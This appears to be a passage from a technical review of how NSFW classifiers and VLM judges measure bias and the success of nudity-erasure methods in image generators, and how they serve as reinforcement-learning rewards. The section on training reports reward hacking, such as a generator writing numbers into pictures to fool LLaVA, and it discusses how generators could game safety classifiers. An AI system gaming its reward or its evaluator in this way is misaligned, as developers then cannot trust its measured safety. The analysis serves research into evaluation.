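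Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, applied a similar method to Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 50 images for each prompt of the form "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru", covering 27 countries. A detector with the same five classes as NSFW-CNN scored the images. The average "sexy" score was 0.26 for "woman" and 0.04 for "man". By country, the average for women was 0.77 for Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia, 0.62 for Mexico, 0.39 for India, 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for Britain.

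These scores support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Women from Latin American countries had by far the highest scores, but Egyptian women, whom Ghosh and Caliskan also describe as highly sexualised, scored 0.28, below American women. Ethiopian and Japanese women scored lower than British women. The exact values are also doubtful, because the average "sexy" and "neutral" scores for Colombian women add up to 1.24, and the probabilities of separate classes should never add up to more than 1.

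Ghosh and Caliskan recognise that critics could attribute the pattern to the detector instead of Stable Diffusion. They answer that, in earlier research, this detector missed more NSFW images than human annotators did, so it should understate the problem. But a detector can understate sexual content for every group and still create a false difference between groups. Suppose 30% of a generator's pictures are revealing for each of two nationalities. If the detector catches 40% of the revealing pictures of one and 80% of the other, and flags no other pictures, the measured rates will be 12% and 24%. Both rates are too low, and the detector alone causes the twofold difference.

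The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. They found that pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips. This suggests that Stable Diffusion did depict these groups differently, although the detector scores cannot show by how much.

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, which analyzed 26,400 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. They noticed that both models showed women with more bare skin around the neck, shoulders and chest than men, and an NSFW detector flagged the women more often. Citing the Guardian's investigation, they acknowledge that detectors may flag women more readily, but they still treat the flag rates as useful evidence and do not correct for the bias. Their detector came from the same developer as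 Ghosh and Caliskan's, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Human ratings as a comparison

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, used human raters instead of a detector. They recruited 60 social media users in Britain who were women or non-binary, because they expected experience to affect what people see as sexualised. Three raters scored each of 1,200 generated pictures of women, men and non-binary people on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). Agreement between raters was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. About 22% of the ratings were 4 or higher.

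The average ratings for pictures of women and men differed clearly only when the descriptions were flattering, by about 0.4 points. The difference was less than 0.05 points for neutral descriptions, such as "a woman with narrow lips", and even smaller for unflattering ones. It isn't clear which gender had the higher ratings, because the paper's text seems to reverse the direction in which its statistics program normally reports differences.

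These small differences show that a large gender gap is not inevitable when people rate the pictures. They do not refute the detector studies, because Dinkar and colleagues used different prompts and mostly different generators. Human ratings can also be biased, since a rater may consider a bare shoulder more sexual on a woman than on a man. The raters in this study also saw the prompt, which specified the person's gender.

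### Separating the two biases

Matched pairs can isolate the detector's bias. Researchers could take 200 harmless photographs of men and edit each one to show a woman with the same pose, clothing and framing. If the detector flags only the woman in 30 pairs and only the man in 5, differences in pose, clothing or framing cannot explain the gap. People would need to check the edited pictures, because editing might also make the clothes tighter or the pose more suggestive. Pictures of bare chests would need to be handled separately, since many policies have different rules for women and men. Mauro's test with the bra applied the same principle to one person.

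To measure the generator's bias, researchers need human labels for both flagged and unflagged pictures from each group. With these, they can estimate the detector's error rates for each group and use Rogan and Gladen's correction. For example, suppose a detector flags 20% of a generator's pictures of women and 5% of its pictures of men. The labels show a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 for women, and 0.70 and 0.01 for men:

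women: (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 12.5%

men: (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) ≈ 5.8%

In this example, the generator sexualises women about twice as much as men, not four times as much. Both estimates would be rough if the labelled sample were small, as with any use of this correction.

The labels should depend as little as possible on the raters' views of women and men. Researchers can hide the prompt from raters and ask them about visible details, such as which body parts are uncovered and whether the picture is a headshot, before asking whether it is sexualised. If pictures of women and men with the same visible details get different ratings, the raters may be applying a double standard.

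For a different part of their study, Doh and colleagues cropped every picture to the face. Running the NSFW detector on those crops would show whether it gives women higher scores even when no body is visible.

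## The same images under different judges

The bias audits ran the same classifiers on pictures of different people. Researchers can also keep the pictures the same and change the judge, meaning the classifier whose flags determine how safe a generator looks. Any change in the score then comes from the classifier rather than the generator.

### The standard test

Many papers on safer generators use Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), the test set that Schramowski and colleagues published with their safety method. It contains 4,703 prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion. The researchers chose 26 keywords for seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they searched Lexica, the gallery that Qu and colleagues also used for UnsafeBench, and kept the prompts behind the top 250 pictures.

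The search compared the keywords with pictures, not with prompts, so the prompts often look harmless. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. Many of the prompts also produce safe pictures, so each picture has to be judged. Schramowski and colleagues flag a picture if either Q16 or NudeNet does. They include NudeNet because Q16's training photographs contain little or no explicit nudity.

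Combining two classifiers in this way finds more unsafe pictures, but it also combines their false flags. If Q16 wrongly flags 8% of safe pictures and NudeNet wrongly flags 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the combination wrongly flags nearly 10%.

One of I2P's two metrics, the inappropriate probability, is the share of all pictures that the judge flags. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 it was 39% overall, and by category it ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

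Expected maximum inappropriateness estimates the share of flagged images from the worst of 25 prompts. A program draws 25 prompts at random, calculates the share of flagged images for each and keeps the highest share. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Stable Diffusion scored 96%, so someone who tries 25 of these prompts should expect at least one to produce almost entirely flagged images.

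With the strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' safety method, the inappropriate probability fell to 9%. They assume that most of the remaining flags are mistakes and put the judge's false positive rate at about the same 9%. If they are right, the usual calculation understates how well the method works. The second-strongest setting scored 13%, which is a reduction of two thirds from 39%. Subtracting the false flags from both figures, as Rogan and Gladen's correction does, gives a reduction of 87%:

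1 − (0.13 − 0.09) / (0.39 − 0.09) ≈ 0.87

The judge's recall cancels out of this calculation if it is the same for both sets of pictures. But the 9% is an assumption, and any truly inappropriate pictures among those flags would make the corrected figure too favourable.

False flags distort the maximum even more. Suppose a generator makes only safe pictures and the judge wrongly flags 9% of them at random. Among 25 prompts with ten pictures each, the prompt with the most flagged pictures will have about three on average, so the generator scores about 30%. The score also rises with the number of prompts. With 200 prompts for shocking images, even the strongest safety setting scored close to 100%. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this largely to Q16's false positives, and they used only 25 prompts for their main results.

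A judge that covers many kinds of content can also hide a real improvement in one of them. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers removed sexual images from its training data, but its inappropriate probability on I2P as a whole was 40%, about the same as the older version's 39%. On Schramowski and colleagues' "japanese body" test for 50 countries, with NudeNet as the only judge, the rate fell from about 35% to 12%. The two tests also use different prompts, so the judge isn't the whole explanation. Still, most of I2P concerns content such as violence, which a filter for sexual images wouldn't remove.

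### One detector, many rules

Researchers who study nudity in generated images often use NudeNet without Q16. Many of their papers are about concept erasure, which means stopping a trained generator from producing a chosen kind of content, usually by changing its weights.

The NudeNet threshold varies widely between papers. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results at a threshold of 0.45, and *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) uses 0.6. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) use 0.8 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* because they think NudeNet flags pictures too readily at lower thresholds.

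The body parts that count also vary. Schramowski and colleagues' genitalia-only rule is the narrowest. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses six classes: female breasts, male breasts, female genitalia, male genitalia, buttocks and anus. Han and Li's results also include feet, bellies and armpits.

Suppose a generator makes a picture of a barefoot woman in a loose, open shirt. NudeNet finds exposed feet with a score of 0.83, an exposed belly with 0.66 and an exposed female breast with 0.52. The table shows how the same output leads to different results.

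| Classes that count | Threshold | Detections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genitalia only | 0.6 | 0 | Safe |
| Six classes | 0.45 | 1 | Unsafe |
| Six classes | 0.6 | 0 | Safe |
| Six classes plus feet, bellies and armpits | 0.6 | 2 | Unsafe |
| Six classes plus feet, bellies and armpits | 0.8 | 1 | Unsafe |

In the last two rows, the picture counts as unsafe because of the woman's feet and belly. The score for her breast, which most people would consider the only reason to flag the picture, falls below the threshold.

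The results also depend on what each paper counts. Schramowski and colleagues count pictures, while Han and Li's table counts detections, so one picture could add two to their total. Xiang and colleagues count test cases, which can include several pictures, and a case fails if any of its pictures fails.

### Recounting the ForceForget results

Han and Li's erasure method, ForceForget, trains a generator with a reward that includes a classifier's score. They compared it with ten other erasure methods on I2P, and each method made one picture for each of the 4,703 prompts. NudeNet found 38 exposed body parts in ForceForget's pictures, but 28 of these were feet, bellies or armpits, and only ten were parts that most nudity policies would cover.

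Removing those three classes changes the ranking of the methods. SAFREE, which steers the generator away from unsafe content without retraining it, drops from fourth place to sixth. If only genitalia count, as under the original I2P rule, Co-Erasing comes first with no detections and ForceForget has four.

These counts are very small, with four detections in 4,703 pictures, or less than 0.1%. If ForceForget and Co-Erasing were equally likely to produce each detection, all four would come from the same method one time in eight. The evidence is even weaker if two detections came from the same picture. A few misses by NudeNet could also reverse the order of the two methods.

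Including feet and bellies may penalise methods for keeping people in the picture. If a user asks for a naked woman on a beach, one method might produce a barefoot woman in a dress and another an empty beach. Under the long list of classes, the woman's feet count against the first method, although it kept more of the request. Han and Li themselves criticise erasure methods that remove harmless content along with the nudity.

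Liu and colleagues ran a general object detector on the pictures that ten erasure methods made from prompts for naked people. For some methods, such as Receler, up to 38.58% of the pictures had no detectable person. A nudity detector has nothing to flag in these pictures, so they count as successes even though the person is missing.

### Flags without recognisable nudity

Xiang and colleagues found very different failure rates depending on the judge. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of nude pictures and edited versions with clothes, then ran stress tests designed to make the nudity reappear. NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.45, found failures in 30.5% of cases on the UDA test and 19.5% on TINA+. A stricter check of the same images found no failures on either test.

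The stricter check asks the VLM classifier LlavaGuard whether sexual anatomy is recognisable and whether the whole picture is a nude. A picture fails only if it meets two conditions. Both answers must lean clearly towards yes, and either the first answer must lean strongly towards yes or NudeNet must detect a relevant body part with a score of at least 0.70. A NudeNet detection can therefore tip a borderline case, but it can't fail a picture by itself.

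Xiang and colleagues set the thresholds for this check using 83 labelled pictures. The check correctly flagged 15 of them, wrongly flagged none, correctly passed 64 and missed 4. Its recall was 15 out of 19, or 79%. With so few pictures, the true recall could plausibly be from about 57% to 92%, and the false positive rate could be as high as about 5%. Even these ranges are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the thresholds to suit the same labels.

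The check's misses alone are unlikely to explain the difference on UDA. NudeNet flagged 36 of the 118 cases, and if all 36 had been real failures, a check with 79% recall would almost certainly have caught some. It caught none, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, or between 4% and 5% if the recall is near the bottom of its range. This assumes that the check works as well on the altered generator's pictures as on the 83 labelled ones.

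In Xiang and colleagues' examples, NudeNet flagged blurred areas, male torsos, covered people, suits of armour and puppets. Some of these are plain mistakes. The blurs are more debatable, because the altered generator sometimes covers a body with a smudge that resembles censorship instead of drawing clothes. Xiang and colleagues count this as success, but a children's service might not want to show a censored nude at all.

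The table compares both judges on some of the methods in the paper. Lower figures are better.

| Method | UDA, NudeNet | UDA, stricter check | TINA+, NudeNet | TINA+, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 39.8% | 100% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
| SalUn | 13.4% | 0% | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
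| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0% | 19.5% | 0% |

VisualErase has by far the lowest failure rate on TINA+ under both judges, so that result doesn't depend on the stricter check. On UDA, it moves from fourth among the nine methods in the paper under NudeNet to a tie for first under the stricter check. SalUn has the second-lowest rate on TINA+ under NudeNet but ties for the highest under the stricter check, although the differences between the older methods there are small enough to be chance. Several of the older methods' UDA percentages are possible with 142 cases but not with 118, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same cases.

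Results from the unmodified generator give a reason to doubt the stricter check. On ordinary prompts for nudity, NudeNet detected it in 94.1% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's cases, while the stricter check detected it in 35.6%. Correcting for a recall of 79% raises the stricter check's figure only to about 45%. Either NudeNet was wrong about roughly half of the cases from a generator that readily produces nudes, or the stricter check misses far more than its 83 labels suggest. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since a bare male chest doesn't count as nudity under the stricter check.

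### Nudity without flags

Liu and colleagues report almost the opposite problem, that NudeNet misses too many nude pictures. They tested it and Q16 on equal numbers of nude and safe pictures from three sources. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the precision and recall in their paper.

| Source of pictures | NudeNet, recall | NudeNet, false positives | Q16, recall | Q16, false positives |
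|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet dataset | 49.9% | 0.5% | 38.7% | 17.2% |
| LAION | 51.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | 56.9% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

NudeNet found only about half of the nudes, even in the dataset its developers collected. It hardly ever flagged a safe picture. The labels for the generated pictures depend on whether the prompt asked for nudity, but a prompt for a nude can produce a picture that shows no nudity, so the true recall on the generated pictures may be somewhat higher.

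Q16 flagged fewer than 6% of the generated nudes. Under the original I2P rule, a generated picture of a topless woman counts as inappropriate only if Q16 flags it, and these results suggest it usually won't.

To rule out unclear pictures, Liu and colleagues selected 300 easily recognisable nudes from each source and checked NudeNet's output by hand. They looked for six kinds of exposed body part in each picture, or 1,800 items per source. NudeNet missed a visible part in 21.1% of the items from its own dataset, 24.8% of those from LAION and 11.9% of those from Stable Diffusion. It reported a part that wasn't there in less than 1% of the items from each source.

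These miss rates are misleadingly low because they count all six parts for every picture, although most pictures don't show all six and an absent part can't be missed. In the NudeNet dataset, the 21.1% rate represents 379 misses out of 1,800 items. If each picture showed two of the six parts on average, NudeNet would have missed 379 of the 600 parts shown, or 63%.

Liu and colleagues report that NudeNet found at least one exposed body part in 68% of the clear nudes from its own dataset, 58% of those from LAION and 73% of those from Stable Diffusion. (The 58% is from their table, but their text gives the lowest figure as 68%.) A filter relying on NudeNet would therefore pass more than a quarter of the clear nudes from each source as safe.

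Liu and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues can both be right about NudeNet, because they looked at different kinds of pictures. Liu and colleagues' safe generated pictures came from simple prompts, such as one for a girl playing by a lake, and a generator that had not been altered to avoid any content. Xiang and colleagues looked at what remains after erasure, including half-covered bodies and person-shaped smudges. These pictures are much harder to classify. A false positive rate of 0.2% on ordinary generated pictures is therefore a poor guide to the rate on an altered generator's output, which is the rate researchers need when they compare erasure methods.

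As a replacement, Liu and colleagues trained their own classifier on pictures from the same three sources. It found 99.0% of the generated nudes and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the safe generated pictures. On the NudeNet dataset, however, it wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe pictures, compared with NudeNet's 0.5%. It was also trained on pictures like the test pictures, an advantage that inflated other classifiers' scores in T2ISafety. Its high score on Stable Diffusion's ordinary pictures doesn't show how it would classify the smudges that Xiang and colleagues describe.

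### Rankings under three judges

Kil and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, because they gave the same pictures both to NudeNet or Q16 and to a VLM, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Their method, EBSG, steers the generator away from unsafe content in the parts of a picture where that content starts to appear. They compared EBSG with eleven other methods or settings on four sets of prompts for nudity.

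The VLM gives each picture one of four labels. For nudity, "not relevant" means there is no person, "safe" means a fully covered person, "partial" covers cases such as swimwear or underwear, and "full" means explicit nudity. The main score, called the safety rate, is the share of pictures labeled safe or partial.

The table compares EBSG with SAFREE+SGF, a combination of two earlier methods. It shows the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged and the share that the VLM labelled "full".

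| Prompt set | Pictures | SAFREE+SGF, NudeNet | SAFREE+SGF, VLM | EBSG, NudeNet | EBSG, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff | 142 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 16.2% | 1.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 79 | 1.3% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 12.5% | 18.6% | 42.5% | 15.4% |
| P4DN | 151 | 6.0% | 25.8% | 9.3% | 2.6% |

NudeNet flagged fewer pictures from SAFREE+SGF than from EBSG on all four sets, and no other method had a lower rate on any of them. The VLM found less full nudity in EBSG's pictures on all four sets, and EBSG also had the highest safety rate on each. A paper that used only one of these judges could find either method clearly better, depending on which judge it used.

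The disagreement goes in both directions. On P4DN, the VLM labelled 39 of SAFREE+SGF's pictures "full", but NudeNet flagged only 9, so it passed at least 30 of the 39. At a threshold of 0.8, NudeNet may well have missed many real nudes. On MMA-Diffusion, NudeNet flagged 425 of EBSG's pictures, at least 271 of which the VLM did not label "full".

Some of those 271 pictures may be safe ones that NudeNet wrongly flagged, such as people in swimwear. Others may show nudity that is acceptable under the VLM's instructions. The instructions give a topless person wearing something below the waist as an example of "partial", which counts towards the safety rate. But they also list fully exposed breasts under "full", so the VLM may have to choose between two labels that fit the same picture. A service that bans all toplessness might agree with NudeNet about many of EBSG's pictures.

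These differences are larger than the normal variation between runs. When Kil and colleagues repeated three of the nudity tests three times with the VLM as judge, the standard deviation of a method's safety rate was between 1 and 5 percentage points.

### Harmless pictures that count as failures

The "not relevant" label is meant for pictures that pass as safe only because they are damaged, a problem that also affected Leng and colleagues' comparison. On Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet flagged 8.9% of the pictures from the erasure method RECE, compared with 11.4% for EBSG. The VLM found no full nudity in RECE's pictures but labelled 45.6% of them "not relevant". RECE's safety rate was 54.4%, compared with 96.2% for EBSG.

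Calling the 54.4% a "safety rate" is misleading, because a picture without a person contains no nudity. RECE's pictures were safe by this test, but many were useless to someone who wanted a picture of a person. A "not relevant" picture isn't necessarily damaged either. In a further test of EBSG, Kil and colleagues checked every picture with this label and found that all were coherent but had drifted from the request. Reporting explicit nudity and loss of content separately would be clearer.

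For content other than nudity, Kil and colleagues compared the VLM with Q16 at a threshold of 0.7. They took six of the seven I2P categories and used the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 scores in each. EBSG ranked first under both judges for shocking images, harassment and hate, but another method ranked first under Q16 for violence, self-harm and illegal activity.

For self-harm, SLD-Max, the strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' method, ranked best under Q16 and worst under the VLM. Q16 flagged 8 of its 60 pictures (13.3%), while the VLM rated only 3 of them safe or partial, a safety rate of 5.0%. The unmodified generator's safety rate was 43.3%. EBSG had the highest safety rate, 58.3%, but Q16 flagged 55.0% of its pictures.

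Besides the 5.0% that passed, SLD-Max's other 95% may include some pictures that showed no self-harm. The VLM's instructions class a picture with no people and no sign of self-harm as "not relevant", so a peaceful landscape would count as a failure, though a developer who only wants to prevent pictures of self-harm would accept it. "Safe" pictures must still relate to the subject, such as a calm medical scene or a poster about mental health.

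### Checking the VLM against people

Kil and colleagues had 20 volunteers label 400 generated pictures in eight categories, using shortened versions of the VLM's instructions. They kept the 328 pictures with at least three votes and compared the majority label with the VLM's. The two labels matched on 62.2% of the pictures. When "safe" and "partial" counted as one label, as they do in the safety rate, agreement rose to 82.6%.

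Agreement on the three labels was highest for sexual content, at 93.0%, and lowest for harassment, at 70.0%. Each category had about 40 pictures, so these figures are rough. The order is plausible, though, because exposed skin is easier to identify than harassment, which depends on what is happening between people.

The paper's precision and recall figures make it possible to reconstruct the full comparison.

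| | People: safe or partial | People: full | People: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM: safe or partial | 160 | 2 | 2 | 164 |
| VLM: full | 51 | 32 | 2 | 85 |
| VLM: not relevant | 0 | 0 | 79 | 79 |
| Total | 211 | 34 | 83 | 328 |

Almost all the VLM's errors were false alarms. It labelled 85 pictures "full", and people agreed on only 32 of them, or 37.6%. It missed just two of the 34 pictures that people considered full violations. The VLM is therefore good at finding clear violations, but it counted two and a half times as many full violations as people did. The safety rate on these pictures was 50% according to the VLM and 64% according to people.

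As in Fiedler's comparison of two language models, the rankings could be wrong if one method's pictures cause more false alarms than another's. The pictures came in equal numbers from unmodified Stable Diffusion, SAFREE and EBSG, but Kil and colleagues report agreement only by category, so their figures can't show whether false alarm rates differed between methods.

In a second test, the VLM had to pick the safer picture in each of 672 pairs from an existing benchmark. It was right in 94.7% of the pairs where it made a choice, but it declared a tie in more than half of all pairs. Counting ties as wrong lowers its accuracy to 41.8%, which is still higher than GPT-4o's 35.3% in the benchmark's published results.

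None of these checks gives comparable agreement figures for NudeNet or Q16 on the same 328 pictures, so they don't show which judge is more accurate. The VLM's 93.0% agreement with people on nudity is a good reason to take its nudity results seriously. Its agreement on self-harm was 82.1%, measured on only 39 pictures, which leaves much more doubt about the reversal between SLD-Max and EBSG.

Kil and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues each introduced a new judge, and each team's own method ranks higher under its new judge than under NudeNet on at least one test. Their criticisms of NudeNet are reasonable, and both teams deserve credit for also publishing the NudeNet results. But researchers who can choose between several judges may unintentionally favour one that suits their method. They can reduce this risk by fixing the judge, threshold and class list before they see any results, and by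 publishing the raw scores so that others can apply a different rule.

A small number of human labels can settle many of these disputes. If two judges both sort pictures into safe and unsafe, they can differ in accuracy only on the pictures where they disagree, so people need to label only those to find out which judge is more accurate. For SAFREE+SGF on P4DN, that might be only a few dozen pictures. The labellers should not know which method made each picture or how either judge classified it. To estimate the true unsafe rate, researchers would also need labels for a random sample of the remaining pictures, because both judges can make the same mistake.

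## Training a generator on a classifier's score

The judges in these comparisons graded generators that had already finished training. To train a generator on a classifier's score, developers usually use reinforcement learning. The generator produces an image, the image gets a number called a reward based on the classifier's score, and the training process adjusts the generator to make images with high rewards more likely.

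### From a score to a training signal

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step as a separate decision. From the prompt and the current noisy picture, the network predicts the average of the possible next pictures, which are slightly cleaner, and the program adds a little random noise to this prediction. Because of the noise, one prompt can lead to many different pictures, and the program can calculate exactly how likely each step was. It can't calculate exactly how likely the finished picture was, because countless sequences of steps could lead to it.

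Training repeats the following cycle:

1. The generator makes a batch of pictures, and the program records every step.
2. The classifier scores each finished picture.
3. The program compares each score with the average for the same prompt.
4. The program adjusts the network so that the steps behind above-average pictures become more likely and the steps behind below-average pictures become less likely.

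The next cycle starts with new pictures from the adjusted generator. The objective is the average reward over all training prompts and all the pictures that the generator makes for them:

objective = average of reward(picture, prompt)

To increase it, each update moves the network's settings in this direction:

average over pictures of [A × sum over steps of ∇ log p(next picture | current picture, prompt)]

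Here p is the probability of a step, and ∇ log p is the change in the settings that raises this probability fastest. The advantage A is the picture's reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose a generator makes four pictures for the prompt "naked", with rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The average reward is 0.4, and the advantages are about −0.9, −0.4, −0.4 and 1.7. The update makes the steps that produced the 0.8 picture more likely. It is equally strong whether that picture shows a clothed woman, in which case clothes become more common, or a nude whose odd colours caused a classifier error, in which case odd colours become more common.

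Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If all four pictures are equally explicit and their scores differ only by thousandths, the advantages will still be about as large as in the example, so the generator will learn from meaningless differences.

The method needs only the classifier's score, not its internal calculations, so any of the classifiers described earlier could supply the reward, including a hosted moderation service.

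Training a generator on a few prompts can change its output for many others. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts about 45 common animals, and the effects carried over to other animals and, to a lesser extent, to everyday objects. This helps safety training, because nobody can list every prompt that might produce a nude image. But if the generator learns to fool the classifier on the training prompts, it could also do so on others.

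### Clipping and the penalty for drift

The program often makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the generator has changed, so the recorded steps no longer reflect exactly what it would do. The program corrects for this by weighting each step by a ratio:

ratio = probability of the step now / probability of the step when the generator took it

This correction becomes unreliable when the ratio is far from 1. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond a small range. Black and colleagues set the limit at 0.01%, so once a good step has become 0.01% more likely, increasing its probability further brings no benefit until the next batch.

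Clipping limits how fast the generator changes but doesn't cap the total change, so tiny changes can add up. If all 50 steps behind a picture become 0.01% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 0.5% more likely. After 200 cycles in the same direction, it would be about 2.7 times as likely as at the start.

A penalty for drifting from the original model limits the total change. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, train the generator to minimise this quantity:

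−a × reward + b × sum over steps of KL(new model's step, original model's step)

The numbers a and b set the balance between reward and penalty. KL, which Gao and colleagues used for language models, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Both models add the same amount of noise at each step, so the penalty grows with the squared distance between their predictions.

Fan and colleagues trained a generator on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" with and without the penalty. Without it, the generator could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. Black and colleagues used no penalty. They looked through the saved versions of each generator, chose the last one before the pictures began to deteriorate, and reported higher rewards than Fan and colleagues on the same four prompts.

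The penalty measures how much the generator has changed, regardless of whether the change is good, which is a drawback in safety training. Replacing a nude with a clothed woman is a large change, while a slight colour shift that lowers the NSFW score may be a small one. A strong penalty could therefore lead the generator to learn the colour shift instead.

### Rewards that generators exploited

Black and colleagues give examples of reward hacking. They rewarded a generator for pictures with the requested number of animals, as judged by the vision-language model LLaVA. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. When they rewarded pictures whose files were hard to compress, the generator eventually produced only noise.

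None of these rewards concerned safety, but they could still affect the results of a safety test. A reward for attractive pictures shifted a generator from natural-looking images to artistic drawings. Training on a VLM's descriptions made nearly all the pictures more cartoon-like or artistic. Several NSFW classifiers are less accurate on painterly images, so even training for beauty might lower a generator's measured unsafe rate.

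### ForceForget's two rewards

Han and Li used this method to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Later in 2026, *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* presented another approach, which monitors generation while turning NSFW prompts into safe images.

ForceForget trains on only four prompts: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". In each cycle, the generator makes 32 pictures, and an open NSFW classifier scores them for "neutral" and "porn":

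safety reward = neutral score − 2 × porn score

An explicit picture with a neutral score of 0.05 and a porn score of 0.90 gets a reward of −1.75. A picture of a clothed person with a neutral score of 0.95 and a porn score of 0.01 gets 0.93.

Many NSFW classifiers have other classes, such as "sexy" or "drawing". If this one does, the generator could raise its reward without making neutral pictures. Suppose it redraws the explicit picture as an equally explicit cartoon, and the porn score falls to 0.10 while the neutral score stays at 0.05. The reward rises from −1.75 to −0.15.

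Han and Li added a second reward because the classifier recognises only a limited range of content. A generator trained on the safety reward alone could make arbitrary pictures, as long as the classifier found nothing pornographic in them. For the alignment reward, a captioning program describes each picture, and a filter deletes words such as "nude" and "breast" from the description. "A nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". CLIP then measures how well the picture matches two texts:

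alignment reward = match with the cleaned caption + match with "a photo of person wearing cloth"

The program scales the safety and alignment rewards to the same range and adds them.

The cleaned caption protects less than it seems to, because it describes the picture and not the user's request. If the generator responds to "naked" with an empty beach, the caption will be something like "an empty beach", and the picture will match it well. Only the fixed phrase about a person wearing clothes rewards the generator for keeping a person in the picture. That phrase also rewards clothing, so the alignment reward is partly a safety reward.

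Han and Li clip the updates at 0.03%, but their objective has no penalty for drifting from the original model. They found that the two rewards worked slowly on their own, so they added a small trainable layer that changes how the generator processes the last four of the prompt's 77 text positions.

### Training with one reward at a time

To test whether both rewards were necessary, Han and Li trained the generator with each one alone. Every ten epochs (rounds of training), they ran it on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P and measured the share of pictures in which NudeNet found no exposed breasts, genitalia, buttocks or anus, which they call the nudity removal rate. They also used CLIP to measure how well the generator's pictures matched 1,000 ordinary captions.

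| Epoch | Safety reward only: nudity removal | Safety reward only: prompt match | Alignment reward only: nudity removal | Alignment reward only: prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.8% | 31.05 | 91.9% | 31.15 |
| 20 | 90.1% | 30.64 | 92.5% | 31.05 |
| 30 | 95.7% | 30.26 | 93.6% | 31.02 |
| 40 | 96.2% | 21.16 | 93.5% | 30.94 |
| 50 | 96.1% | 29.84 | 93.9% | 31.01 |

With the safety reward alone, nudity removal rose from about 91% to 96%, while the prompt-matching score fell from 31.05 to 29.84. The score of 21.16 at epoch 40 may be a misprint, since the scores before and after it are 30.26 and 29.84, and the generator would have had to recover almost completely within ten epochs. Even without this value, prompt matching fell steadily on captions that had nothing to do with nudity.

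"Nudity removal rate" is a misleading term, because a picture counts as a success even if the original generator would not have produced a nude for that prompt. Han and Li report a rate of 78.3% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is similar to the version they trained. The improvement from 91% to 96% is easier to judge as a drop in flagged pictures, from 86 to 36 out of 931.

The NSFW classifier seems to account for only part of ForceForget's success, and much of the rest may come from the phrase about clothes. After ten epochs, the alignment reward had removed slightly more nudity than the safety reward. After 50, NudeNet flagged about 57 pictures with the alignment reward and 36 with the safety reward, and prompt matching had hardly changed. Han and Li write that the generator struggles to erase nudity with the alignment reward alone, which seems stronger than their figures support.

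Training with both the safety and alignment rewards for 60 epochs gave a nudity removal rate of 98.0%, better than either reward alone. But the results for other settings are erratic. Doubling the weight of the safety reward lowered the rate to 82.0%, and doubling the weight of the alignment reward lowered it to 91.4%. The drop to 82.0% is hard to explain, since a stronger safety reward would be expected to remove more nudity.

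The weights inside the safety reward had a similarly large effect. Nudity removal was 98.0% when the porn score counted double, 91.0% when the neutral score counted double and 82.9% when the two counted equally. These three rewards differ if the classifier has classes other than "neutral" and "porn". If it has only those two and their scores always add up to 1, the rewards are identical after scaling, and the differences in nudity removal must be due to chance. Han and Li give one result for each setting, so it isn't clear how much of the variation comes from the settings and how much would appear if they repeated the same training.

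They also show some failures in which the trained generator made poor-quality pictures of harmless subjects. They note that reinforcement learning can push a generator towards cartoons and illustrations, as Black and colleagues found.

### A "safe" direction in place of a classifier

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) compute the reward with HPSv2, a CLIP-type model that predicts which pictures people prefer, rather than with a separate NSFW classifier. They use five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". They subtract the average embedding of the unsafe phrases from that of the safe phrases and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, that points from unsafe to safe.

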